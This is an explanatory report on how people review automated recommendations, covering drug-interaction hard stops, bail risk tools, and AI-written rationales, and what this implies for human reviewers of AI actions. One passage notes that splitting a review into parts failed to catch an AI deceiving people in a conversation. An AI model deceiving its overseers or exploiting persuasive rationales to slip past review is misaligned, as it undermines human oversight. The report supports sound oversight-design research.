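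The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, nearly all of them resident physicians, to an intervention group or a control group. When a clinician in the intervention group ordered both drugs together, or ordered one for a patient already taking the other, the system displayed a message that it could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get past this by stating in the order that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist instead of using the ordering system. Because of these exceptions, the researchers called it a "nearly hard stop". For the control group, the hospitals kept their usual practice of having a pharmacist phone the prescriber about the interaction.

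Strom and colleagues defined the desired response as not reordering the drug within ten minutes of the alert. Clinicians gave that response to 111 of 194 alerts in the intervention group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%). The ten-minute limit may exaggerate the difference, because a pharmacist who phoned later could still have persuaded the prescriber to change the order.

More seriously, the measure also did not account for whether the patient needed the drug, so the trial could count it as a success when a clinician gave up on a necessary order. Monitoring of the intervention group found that the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients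 was harmed, but the researchers considered the delays clinically important because the patients needed immediate treatment.

The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months instead of the planned seven. The board had originally objected to the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving the control group without it would be unethical. It allowed the trial to go ahead on condition that the researchers monitor patients for harm.

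The board had to weigh the four delays against any serious bleeds the block prevented. If the intervention group had responded like the control group, clinicians would have abandoned about 26 orders instead of 111. The block therefore led them to abandon about 85 extra orders, or about 21 for each delay. If a delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the block is worthwhile only if it prevents a bleed in more than one of every 21 extra orders abandoned. The published results do not show how many bleeds it prevented. They also do not show which abandoned orders were mistakes, so neither a catch rate nor a false rejection rate is available. Four delays are also too few to support a precise estimate.

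The hospitals kept the pharmacist's phone call. Around 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, which Strom said is sometimes the right treatment, for instance for patients with HIV. The block accepted one such reason, prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Clinicians with any other good reason had to know they could phone the pharmacist, and then do it. A person who meets a hard stop can exercise judgment only if they can quickly reach somebody with the authority to lift it.

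### What reviews of hard stops found

Most published studies of hard stops are favourable. Powers and colleagues found 32 articles. Of those that measured how clinicians delivered care or how patients fared, roughly four-fifths or more reported improvements. Individual hospitals reported fewer blood clots in injured patients, fewer allergic reactions to drugs and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

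Only four of the studies compared a hard stop directly with a soft one. Three favoured the hard stop. The fourth, on reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, found that both kinds of alert improved ordering and neither was better. None of the four compared rates of harm to patients. The best-supported advantage of hard stops is therefore that they change what clinicians do.

Some hard stops may cause so little trouble because wrongly blocking the order does little harm. In one of the four comparisons, which concerned duplicate laboratory tests, the hard stop saved significantly more money. If the software wrongly blocks a duplicate test, the doctor can usually look up the earlier result, but if it wrongly blocks warfarin, a patient who needs protection from clots goes without it.

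*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a broader review published in 2025, covered 69 studies of alerts and prompts, most of which interrupted the prescriber. Almost all the studies found that the alerts improved prescribing, and most of those that measured patients' health found a benefit. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, but an alert they usually override can still help if they heed it in the few cases that matter.

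Strom's trial was one of two exceptions the review singled out. In the other, an alert encouraged doctors to stop preventive antibiotics sooner after heart surgery, and infections at the surgical site rose. The designers wanted shorter courses, and a hospital that measured only course length would have called the alert a success.

### Empty and false reasons

Requiring a reason does not guarantee that prescribers will write one. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007), the largest count, examined 291,890 overrides at six medical centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The software classed each interaction as critical or significant. To override a critical alert, a prescriber had to type a reason, which went to a pharmacist with the order.

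The reason field was blank for 53% of the critical overrides, or about 111,000, even though the system required a reason. The researchers suspected that the software accepted a press of the space bar or the enter key as an answer. Two members of the team judged whether each reason would help a pharmacist assess the danger to the patient. They counted a reason as useful if the prescriber clearly knew about the interaction and had done something to reduce the risk. Only 20% of the critical overrides had a useful reason, or 43% of those with any reason.

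Many of the other entries were true but unhelpful. "Patient has been taking combination" was among the three most common responses at all six centres. The pharmacist cannot tell from this whether the patient has tolerated the drugs well or merely avoided trouble so far, and would have to phone the prescriber to find out.

A prescription may be sound even if the prescriber left the reason field blank. The study cites earlier work by Weingart and colleagues, in which experts reviewed patients' records and judged 95.6% of overrides appropriate. The Veterans Affairs data left out orders that prescribers cancelled after seeing an alert, so the study cannot show whether requiring a reason prevented any mistakes. It does show that the written record did not reliably reflect what prescribers had considered.

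The study suggested replacing the text box with a menu of common reasons. This would prevent blank answers and make the reasons easier to compare, but a prescriber in a hurry can choose a vague first option such as "clinician reviewed" almost as quickly as they can press the space bar. A menu can also make false answers harder to spot, since a reason chosen at random looks the same as one chosen with care.

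The review by Powers and colleagues includes cases of clinicians entering false information. In one hospital, doctors had to complete a pain assessment before they could continue. According to TechTarget's summary, many took the fastest route through the form even when it produced "inaccurate and contradictory clinical documentation". In another study, researchers suspected that staff entered wrong values to stay below the threshold that triggered a hard stop. False entries are worse than blanks because other clinicians may rely on them when treating the patient.

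People also avoided hard stops by doing the work elsewhere. One hospital added a hard stop to its template for chemotherapy notes, requiring doctors to record whether the treatment aimed to cure the patient or to relieve symptoms. The share of notes with this information did not rise, and users reported that they avoided the template. Nobody checked the notes they wrote elsewhere, whereas Strom's clinicians had an approved way around the hard stop, calling the pharmacist, which meant a second person still saw the order. A hospital that looked only at notes written in the template could have concluded that compliance was excellent.

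Ten studies in the Yale review reported users' experiences, and three of them found poor acceptance. Where acceptance was better, researchers credited involving users in the design, revising repeatedly and responding quickly to complaints, and in one study they credited the rarity of the hard stops. *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, similarly recommends that physicians and pharmacists help decide where to put hard stops, so that fewer people feel the need to work around them.

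### Why some reasons changed behaviour

The Veterans Affairs system required a reason, while the antibiotic prompt in Meeker's study let clinicians leave the box empty and still prescribe. Yet the Veterans Affairs system collected over 100,000 blank entries, and the antibiotic prompt reduced unnecessary prescriptions. The two studies measured different things, so their results are not directly comparable, but the differences between the designs suggest what makes a reason worth asking for.

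One difference is that when a clinician left the antibiotic prompt blank, the patient's record stated that there was no justification, and colleagues could read it, which made leaving it blank embarrassing. In the Veterans Affairs system, the pharmacist was supposed to read the reasons, but the researchers thought prescribers might have seen the alert as a private aid to their own decisions rather than a way to communicate with anyone. Laboratory experiments have also tested whether people use automated advice more carefully when they must answer to others for the result.

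The team that maintains the software can also read override comments. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and Ray, 2019) used them to look for malfunctioning alerts. Of 120 alert rules with at least ten comments each, 62 were broken. Ranking the rules by number of comments was no better than random at finding the broken ones, but searching the comments for signs of irritation worked much better. A complaint such as "this patient is not pregnant" is a very useful fault report, even though it is useless as a justification in the medical record. It helps only if somebody reads it and repairs the rule, which would also spare later prescribers from explaining the same false alarm.

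The timing of the request for a reason also matters. The antibiotic prompt appeared while the clinician was placing a single order and could still drop it. When an order session set off several alerts, the Veterans Affairs software asked for only one comment and attached it to all of them. This saved typing, but a comment about one pair of drugs could appear to be the reason for accepting another pair. An AI agent that asked a reviewer to approve ten actions with one explanation would create the same problem. Asking for the reason after the action would be worse, because the reviewer could only defend a decision that had already taken effect.

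The most important difference may be which clinicians had to give a reason. In the antibiotic pilot described in *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, clinicians who followed the recommendation and cancelled the antibiotic did not have to give one, and no default statement appeared in the record. The software also suppressed the alert for patients whose chronic conditions put them outside the guidelines. The clinicians who had to explain themselves were therefore mostly those about to prescribe an antibiotic unwisely.

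The Veterans Affairs alerts were not that precise. For a time they even appeared when a patient took one drug by mouth and used the other on the skin, although such pairs are unlikely to interact. If 95.6% of overrides are appropriate, as Weingart's experts found, a tool that requires a reason for every override makes prescribers explain about 22 sound decisions for every unsound one. The study proposed that the software stop repeating an alert for a patient once the prescriber has given a sensible reason for overriding it.

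Reviewers of AI outputs would face a similar burden if a tool required them to justify every approval, because most of what they approve is sound. The antibiotic trial suggests a narrower design. The tool would require a reason only when a reviewer wants to approve something that a reliable rule has flagged, such as sending a confidential file to an outside address, and the reviewer could reject or correct it without explanation. But if the rule flags mostly harmless files, reviewers will soon learn to respond as the Veterans Affairs prescribers did.

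## Bail recommendations and the cost of departing from them

In many American courts, software rates a defendant before the judge decides on bail, so the judge resembles someone reviewing an AI's output more closely than a prescriber does.

After an arrest, a judge sets the conditions for releasing the defendant until trial. One common condition is money bail, a sum the defendant must post. People who cannot pay stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

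The software estimates the risk of pretrial misconduct, which is when a defendant misses a court date or gets arrested again. Whether a judge should release a defendant with a 20% chance of missing court also depends on how bad a missed court date is compared with jailing someone who would have turned up. A recommendation builds in an answer to that question by setting a cutoff, and the same scores could be used with many different cutoffs. In Silver's terms, the score is informative guidance and the recommendation is suggestive guidance, although labeling a score "high risk" already suggests a decision.

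Courts often introduce scores and recommendations together, so researchers cannot tell which changed judges' decisions. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) gives an example from US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after officials removed release recommendations from their risk tool, but the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Albright found a better test in Kentucky, where judges had scores before they had recommendations.

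### Kentucky adds a recommendation

From March 2011, Kentucky's court officers scored each defendant with 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 or more high risk. An officer phoned a judge within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points behind it. The judge then decided in a few minutes.

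On June 8, 2011, House Bill 463 added a recommendation against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright calls release without money bail "lenient bail". High-risk defendants got no recommendation either way, and the scoring stayed the same.

A defendant with another case pending (7 points), a past misdemeanour conviction (2), a missed court date (2) and no verified local address (2) scored 13, so the judge now received a recommendation of lenient bail. If the defendant also had no verified means of support, the score was 14 and the judge received no recommendation.

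To shrink the jail population, the legislature chose a cutoff far more lenient than judges' practice. About 90% of cases scored below 14, but only 32% had received lenient bail before the law. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

### What the law asked of a judge who disagreed

The law's wording is stronger than a recommendation. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), the court "shall" release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. But this duty depends on the judge's own view of the defendant's risk, and the section does not mention the score. *Pretrial Release and HB463* (2011), a commentary posted five days after the law took effect, nevertheless described the law as making the assessment tool compulsory. A later version of the section explicitly requires the court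 to consider the assessment.

The law required judges to issue a written order with reasons in narrower situations, such as when they refused to release a defendant who had earned enough credit to cover bail, at $100 for each day in jail. The act, as published by the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission, also required written reasons when a judge refused to apply its limits on bail amounts to a defendant. The Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011) required them when a judge refused release in certain drug cases. None of these provisions required written reasons merely for setting money bail against the recommendation.

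According to Albright, a judge could in practice override the recommendation by saying a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk". This was a very weak form of forced justification because "flight risk" states a conclusion without the facts behind it, much like the uninformative comments in the Veterans Affairs prescribing records.

### Lenient bail rose where the recommendation applied

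Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who received lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the trend among high-risk defendants, an increase of about half from the base of 31%.

She then compared defendants with nearly identical scores on either side of the cutoff. After the law, scoring just below the cutoff instead of just above it raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. The recommendation doesn't explain all of this, because defendants just below the cutoff also had the label "moderate" instead of "high", and fewer of them had felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points, so subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Judges gave lenient bail to 16% of defendants who scored 14, so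 6.2 points is a relative increase of about 40%.

This figure could still be too high. Before June 2011 the officer could leave out the risk level, but afterwards had to mention it, so some judges may have been responding to a prediction they had not previously heard. To estimate how often this happened, Albright compared cases on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If only the use of risk levels had changed, judges must have used them in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9).

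In the remaining 20% of cases, the new use of the "moderate" label could account for part of the 6.2 points. The label's effect at the upper cutoff was at most 8.1 points, so it could explain at most a fifth of that, or 1.6 points. The recommendation itself therefore raised lenient bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 points in these marginal cases, a relative increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, so hearing "low risk" would have given the judge almost no new information. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

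House Bill 463 also required officers to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. That could have changed which defendants came before judges, so Albright excluded the affected offences. Her data cover less than three months before the law, so her estimate of the earlier gap at the cutoff is imprecise.

### Better prediction or less blame

Albright tests two explanations for why a recommendation might change a judge's decision. One is that it improves the judge's prediction by conveying the defendant's risk. If that were its only effect, Kentucky's recommendation should have changed nothing, because judges already had the risk levels. The other is that it makes a mistake less damaging to the judge personally. In that case, lenient bail should become more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and stay equally common for high-risk ones, which is what happened.

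The cost explanation starts from McKay's point that a judge's mistake on bail is visible only after a lenient decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see who released them, but nobody can tell whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

In Albright's model, a judge compares the expected personal costs of the two decisions. Let p be the chance of misconduct under lenient bail and L its cost to the judge. Let q be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail and D the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge sets money bail when

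p > qD / L

Suppose q is 0.5, D is 10 and L is 100. The judge then sets money bail for anyone with more than a 5% chance of misconduct. If a recommendation of lenient bail halves L for a judge who follows it, the threshold rises to 10%. The judge now releases a defendant with an 8% chance of misconduct, although neither the risk nor the harm to a possible victim has changed. L plays the same role here as in the earlier threshold model.

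Albright told McKay that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". As anecdotal support, her paper reports that judges in New York routinely said in court that the law had forced them to release people. Departing from a recommendation can instead raise L. In Milwaukee, a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

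The test provides stronger evidence against the prediction explanation than for the blame explanation, but it doesn't fully rule out the prediction explanation. Judges knew that "moderate" was riskier than "low", but not what probability either label stood for, so they could have taken the recommendation as a sign that moderate-risk defendants were safer than the judges had thought. This is unlikely to explain the increase among people with no risk factors and minor charges.

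Other explanations fit the results about as well as blame does. A judge who reads "shall" in a statute may comply out of duty. The requirement to give a reason applied to the same cases as the recommendation, so the study cannot separate their effects. Even the small effort of saying a few words on the phone may have discouraged departures, since Goodwin's forecasters made fewer needless changes just because they had to answer a question first. The court data do not measure how much blame judges expected. In a summary on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright writes that algorithms can affect decisions "through preferences as well as predictions", which is broad enough to include these explanations.

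The study also measures how lenient judges were, not whether they released the right people. A recommendation can influence judges even when it is wrong. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which found that officials' arithmetic errors made some recommendations too high or too low and that these errors affected the sentences.

### The same recommendation, applied unevenly

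An earlier draft, Albright (2024), compares defendants by race, which the 2025 draft does not. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. If every judge had followed it, Black defendants overall would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, because they had higher scores on average, but the actual gap after the law was 9.3 points.

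Most of the difference in effect arose because judges in different places responded differently. When Albright accounted for each judge's response to the law, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. Albright suggests that they expected less political protection from it, but the pattern is no longer statistically significant once she accounts for whether a county is rural.

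Some of the law's effect on releases may also have faded. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that by 2016 more than half of Kentucky's initial gain in pretrial releases was gone. It also mentions later changes in the law that gave judges more freedom to ignore recommendations, so the decline does not show that judges simply got used to the recommendations.

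### How good are judges' overrides?

If judges override recommendations for good reasons, getting them to comply does harm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. Judges there receive a report with two risk scores, a recommendation and some facts that the algorithm ignores, such as details of the charges or signs of mental illness. They can override the recommendation for any reason.

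They did so in 18% of cases. The table shows roughly what this means for 1,000 defendants, calculated from the study's rounded percentages.

| Algorithm's recommendation | Defendants | Judge follows it | Judge overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 840 | 739 | 101 |
| Detain | 160 | 74 | 86 |

Judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain but only 12% of recommendations to release. The two kinds of override were nearly equal in number, so judges released about as many people as the algorithm recommended, though not the same group of people.

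A judge who overrides the algorithm does not always disagree with it about a defendant's risk. Some judges want to release more people than the algorithm's designers do. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. When two methods release the same number of people, the one that results in less misconduct has both a higher catch rate and a lower false rejection rate.

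Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved, so the researchers had to estimate it. They relied on the court's shift system, which assigns judges to cases almost at random, so that different judges see similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers extrapolated from these judges to estimate how much misconduct there would be if the court released all such defendants. The findings depend heavily on this extrapolation. Without it, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98% under extreme assumptions about detained defendants.

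With it, an estimated 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% do better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, without releasing any more people.

Far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement, but they were similar to the other judges in age, politics and experience. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who were similar on the facts it used. The two groups differed in how they used the facts it left out. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors noted in the report. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a different defendant, already on pretrial release, was arrested for a serious violent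 crime.

In a survey about money bail, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

### What a limit on overrides would gain and lose

On these estimates, replacing the judges' choices with the algorithm's at the same release rates would prevent about 24 cases of misconduct for every 1,000 defendants released. This is a considerable gain and a stronger argument for restricting overrides than the forecasting and prescribing studies provided.

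Removing judges' discretion would also prevent good overrides. One compromise is to leave discretion only to the judges who use it well, but Angelova and colleagues found that their estimates for individual judges, who averaged about 600 cases each, were generally too imprecise to identify those judges reliably. An organisation that wanted to let only its best reviewers override an AI could face the same problem, especially if it never learns whether the rejected outputs were sound.

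Counting overrides would not distinguish good judges from bad ones, since both override at similar rates. Requiring a reason that the algorithm has not already taken into account would not be enough, because a judge could cite an out-of-state address even if it did not predict misconduct. A more useful rule would accept only reasons that past cases have shown to predict misconduct, although it would also block a judge who noticed something new and important.

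Requiring approval for overrides also has risks. The court's pretrial officers can recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They do so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The approval requirement may prevent some careless recommendations, but it does not appear to encourage officers to speak up for people the algorithm rates too harshly.

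Bail also suits this comparison unusually well because the law limits these judges to one aim, preventing misconduct while releasing most defendants. The results were similar when misconduct meant only missed court dates or only new crimes. When reviewers must weigh several legitimate aims, an override that looks like an error by one measure may be right by another.

### Judges before elections

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) used competitive partisan elections to study how bail judges respond when departing from a recommendation becomes riskier for them. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct rates changed little.

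This fits the idea that L depends on what reviewers expect others to blame them for. If a judge releases someone against a recommendation to detain and the defendant commits a crime, the judge can't point to the recommendation as a defense, and the blame could do more harm when the judge faces an election. The judges went back to their old habits, which suggests that public scrutiny had not changed their minds about who was dangerous.

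Public accountability therefore made judges more likely to follow recommendations without making the system noticeably better at preventing misconduct. It also gave them little reason to worry about jailing people needlessly, since voters cannot see those mistakes. Unlike the clinicians in the antibiotic trial, who had guidelines to follow, bail judges had to work out for themselves which recommendations were wrong, and the threat of losing an election did not help them do so. A company that investigates only the harmful actions its reviewers allow would similarly pressure them to follow every "Recommended: deny", including the mistaken ones.

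## Thinking first, giving reasons and reading the AI's reasons

Kentucky's judges heard a recommendation over the phone with no argument for it. A language model can write an argument for every recommendation, and designers often hope this will help reviewers spot bad recommendations, because the arguments for them should be visibly bad. Researchers tested this in a field experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures tackling social problems.

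### What written rationales changed

MIT Solve received more than 2,200 applications in 2024, and its staff usually reject about half of them in a first screening. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 applications and collected 3,002 decisions. The screeners worked without AI, with only an AI recommendation to pass or fail the application, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

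An earlier paper on the same experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), describes the set-up. The screeners were 156 students and 72 experts, who were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates. Each worked under two of the three conditions. They had two and a half minutes per application, on a timer, and could always read it in full. An application had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's screeners regard three as factual, such as whether the venture has at least a prototype, and two as matters of opinion, such as whether the application deserves an outside reviewer's time. The language model GPT-4 judged all five and recommended failing 28 of the 48 applications.

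| Decisions that matched GPT-4's | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Where GPT-4 said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Where GPT-4 said fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

According to the later paper, people with AI were 19% more likely to align with the AI's recommendations. This probably means 19 percentage points, because a 19% rise from 54% would reach only 64%.

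Most of the increase came from the recommendation alone. The rationale added to it mainly when GPT-4 failed an application on a subjective criterion. In those cases, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they also had a rationale to read. The rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 passed an application or failed it on a factual criterion.

Screeners with AI also failed more applications, by about 9 percentage points, partly because the researchers had set GPT-4 to be strict. It recommended failure whenever its stated confidence that an application met a criterion fell below 75%, a cutoff the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. People working alone failed roughly 31% of applications and GPT-4 failed 58%, so screeners who moved towards GPT-4's recommendations failed more.

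The researchers measured quality by comparing the screeners' decisions with experts' ratings of the applications. In the 2025 conference paper, both groups with AI did better than people working alone, and adding a rationale to the recommendation brought no further improvement. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a revised version of the paper finds that only the bare recommendations improved decisions, although people followed recommendations more when they came with rationales.

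### How a fluent rationale hides a mistake

GPT-4 recommended failing some applications that the experts rated highly. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, says in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that screeners overrode 80% of these mistaken recommendations when they saw only the recommendation, and 40% when they also saw a rationale. He does not say how many decisions these percentages cover.

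A rough calculation suggests that the rationale made screeners worse at telling mistaken failures from sound ones, not just more obedient in general. The calculation counts overriding a mistaken failure as a catch and overriding a sound one as a false rejection, and it assumes that 3 of the 28 recommended failures were mistaken. To match the table, screeners with the bare recommendation must have overridden about 35% of the sound failures, and those with a rationale about 34%. The catch rate halved while the false rejection rate barely changed, so sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.2 to 0.15. Screeners with rationales still overrode GPT-4 about a third of the time, but they were only slightly more likely to do so when it was wrong. The drop is about as large if 1 or 7 of the failures were mistaken. However, the calculation combines figures from an interview and an early paper, so it can only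 indicate the pattern.

Lane and colleagues found that people agreed with GPT-4 more when its rationale was persuasive and when its verdicts on the different criteria were consistent with one another. GPT-4 wrote all the verdicts, so a misreading of the application could affect every one of them. Their consistency is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if five people had judged the criteria separately. GPT-4 also produced the rationale by predicting one word after another, like the rest of its text, rather than by recording how it reached its recommendation.

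Reading a rationale also leaves less time for the application itself. An average reader would need about 50 seconds to read a rationale of around 200 words, which is a third of the time on the timer. The revised paper, as Wright quotes it, blames rationales for "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

Two other experiments observed this substitution more directly. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were judging. Participants liked the explanations, but accepted about as much of the advice as they did without them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The source documents were one click away on the same screen. People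 opened them less often when they had a written explanation, although they did turn to them when the explanation seemed weak. They also rated the documents as the most useful thing on the screen, so a designer who adds an explanation should at least keep the source documents beside it.

Some of MIT Solve's screeners did use rationales critically. When GPT-4 failed an application on a factual criterion, people who clicked around the screen more were more likely to override its decision, especially if they were given its rationale. The clicking may not have caused the overrides, since a person who already doubts a recommendation has a reason to look further. Léonard Boussioux, another of the researchers, says in Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that experts scrutinised the AI's suggestions more than others did but mostly agreed with them in the end.

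In other settings, explanations have also changed how often people follow an AI without making them better at judging when to follow it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that narrative explanations increased reliance both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and did not really improve accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone. Explanations can also reduce reliance. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which an AI predicted from biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" and "she" instead of words about the job, because they suspected gender bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

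*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations reduce overreliance when checking them is much easier than doing the task, because people compare the effort of the two. On the file screen from the first section, a reviewer can check "the sheet named Pay lists 14 salaries" with one click, but has to read the whole file to check "this appears to be a routine report". This may also explain why MIT Solve's rationales had more influence on matters of opinion, since a screener can look in the application for a prototype but cannot look up whether an idea is good enough.

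### Making people think before they see the answer

If reviewers stop thinking once they have an answer to read, a tool can make them start earlier. Cognitive forcing is the name for features that compel a person to deliberate instead of accepting the first answer available. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the idea from research on medical decisions and applied it to AI advice. They tested three versions, which would look like this on the file screen:

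| Design | What happens on the file screen | An easy workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The reviewer chooses Allow or Deny, then sees the recommendation and can change the answer | Click either button, then copy the recommendation |
| Wait | The recommendation appears after a delay | Do something else until it appears |
| Ask | The recommendation appears only when the reviewer clicks for it | Click for it every time |

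The experiment, which had 199 participants, compared these designs with two ordinary kinds of AI explanation and with no AI. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that surveyed its users would be tempted to remove the most effective designs. The benefit was greater for people who score high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The least reflective reviewers, who presumably need the most help, may therefore gain the least.

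Answering first requires reviewers to judge the case unaided, so it suits work they could do alone. It may also make them stubborn. Most of Parkes's novices kept their first answer even when the program gave better advice. Waiting adds time to every case and, like any forced pause, requires that reviewers have something to examine in the meantime. Asking for advice requires reviewers to recognise when they need it.

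Later evidence casts doubt on how much having to request AI advice protects people. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether they had to request the advice or saw it automatically. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, but nearly twice as confident. The experiments show how people handle bad advice, not whether AI helps overall, because a real assistant would often be right. But "I don't know" is often the correct response when a reviewer sees a doubtful output, and having to request advice did little to preserve that response.

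Questions can also make people pause. *Engaging with AI* (2025), which compared several kinds of support, reports that reflective questions led users to think more critically about the AI's suggestions. Showing the AI's confidence helped users follow correct suggestions and resist wrong ones. Detailed explanations of the AI's reasoning did little to change how much users relied on it, although users found them helpful.

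### Two answers, or smaller questions

A tool could also encourage thought by offering more than one answer, since the reviewer then has to compare them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using questions about science, long texts, facts and deception. The language model GPT-5-mini answered each question many times and stated its confidence. For the questions on which it was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation.

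On the 122 questions in the final test, people were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% of the time with the two answers, roughly matching the model alone, which was right 37.7% of the time. With help, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly (about 8 more correct answers) and by 5.3 points on the 76 it had got wrong (about 4 more). The smaller gain was not statistically significant, but with so few questions, the experiment could have missed a modest real benefit.

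Participants also gave the first answer more weight than the second, even when the second was correct, so the list worked much like an ordinary recommendation for them. A designer could randomize the order, but this would also hide which answer is more likely according to the model.

The experiment's other method split each question into smaller ones, nearly nine on average. GPT-5-mini answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the model combined the answers into a final one. There was no sign that this method helped only where the model was already right. The researchers attribute this difference between the two methods to people not seeing the model's answers. But elsewhere the paper states that participants saw the model's proposed answers to the smaller questions, so it is unclear whether hiding answers made the difference.

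Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 10 points on facts that people could search for and by 25 points on questions about long texts, but fell by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. The gain on long texts is weak evidence about human review, because the model passed only 0.5% of those parts to people. It passed them 48.6% of the parts about searchable facts, so they contributed much more to that gain.

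Splitting the task did not help with deception, the kind of error that people who oversee AI most need to catch. Some of these questions required participants to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. The model instead split up the topic of the conversation, for instance into questions about gardening advice, and none of its questions covered whether the AI was deceiving anyone. A reviewer who only answers the parts cannot notice that a question is missing. Seow's more restrictive decision aid had a similar effect. Splitting up a review therefore works best when someone other than the AI under review chooses the parts.

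### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a larger change, in which the tool stops recommending answers. In this hypothesis-driven design, the person considers the possible answers, and the tool supplies evidence for and against each. In Silver's terms, the design replaces suggestive guidance with informative guidance. On the file screen, the reviewer might pick "safe to send" and see that the recipient is a regular client but the spreadsheet has a hidden sheet.

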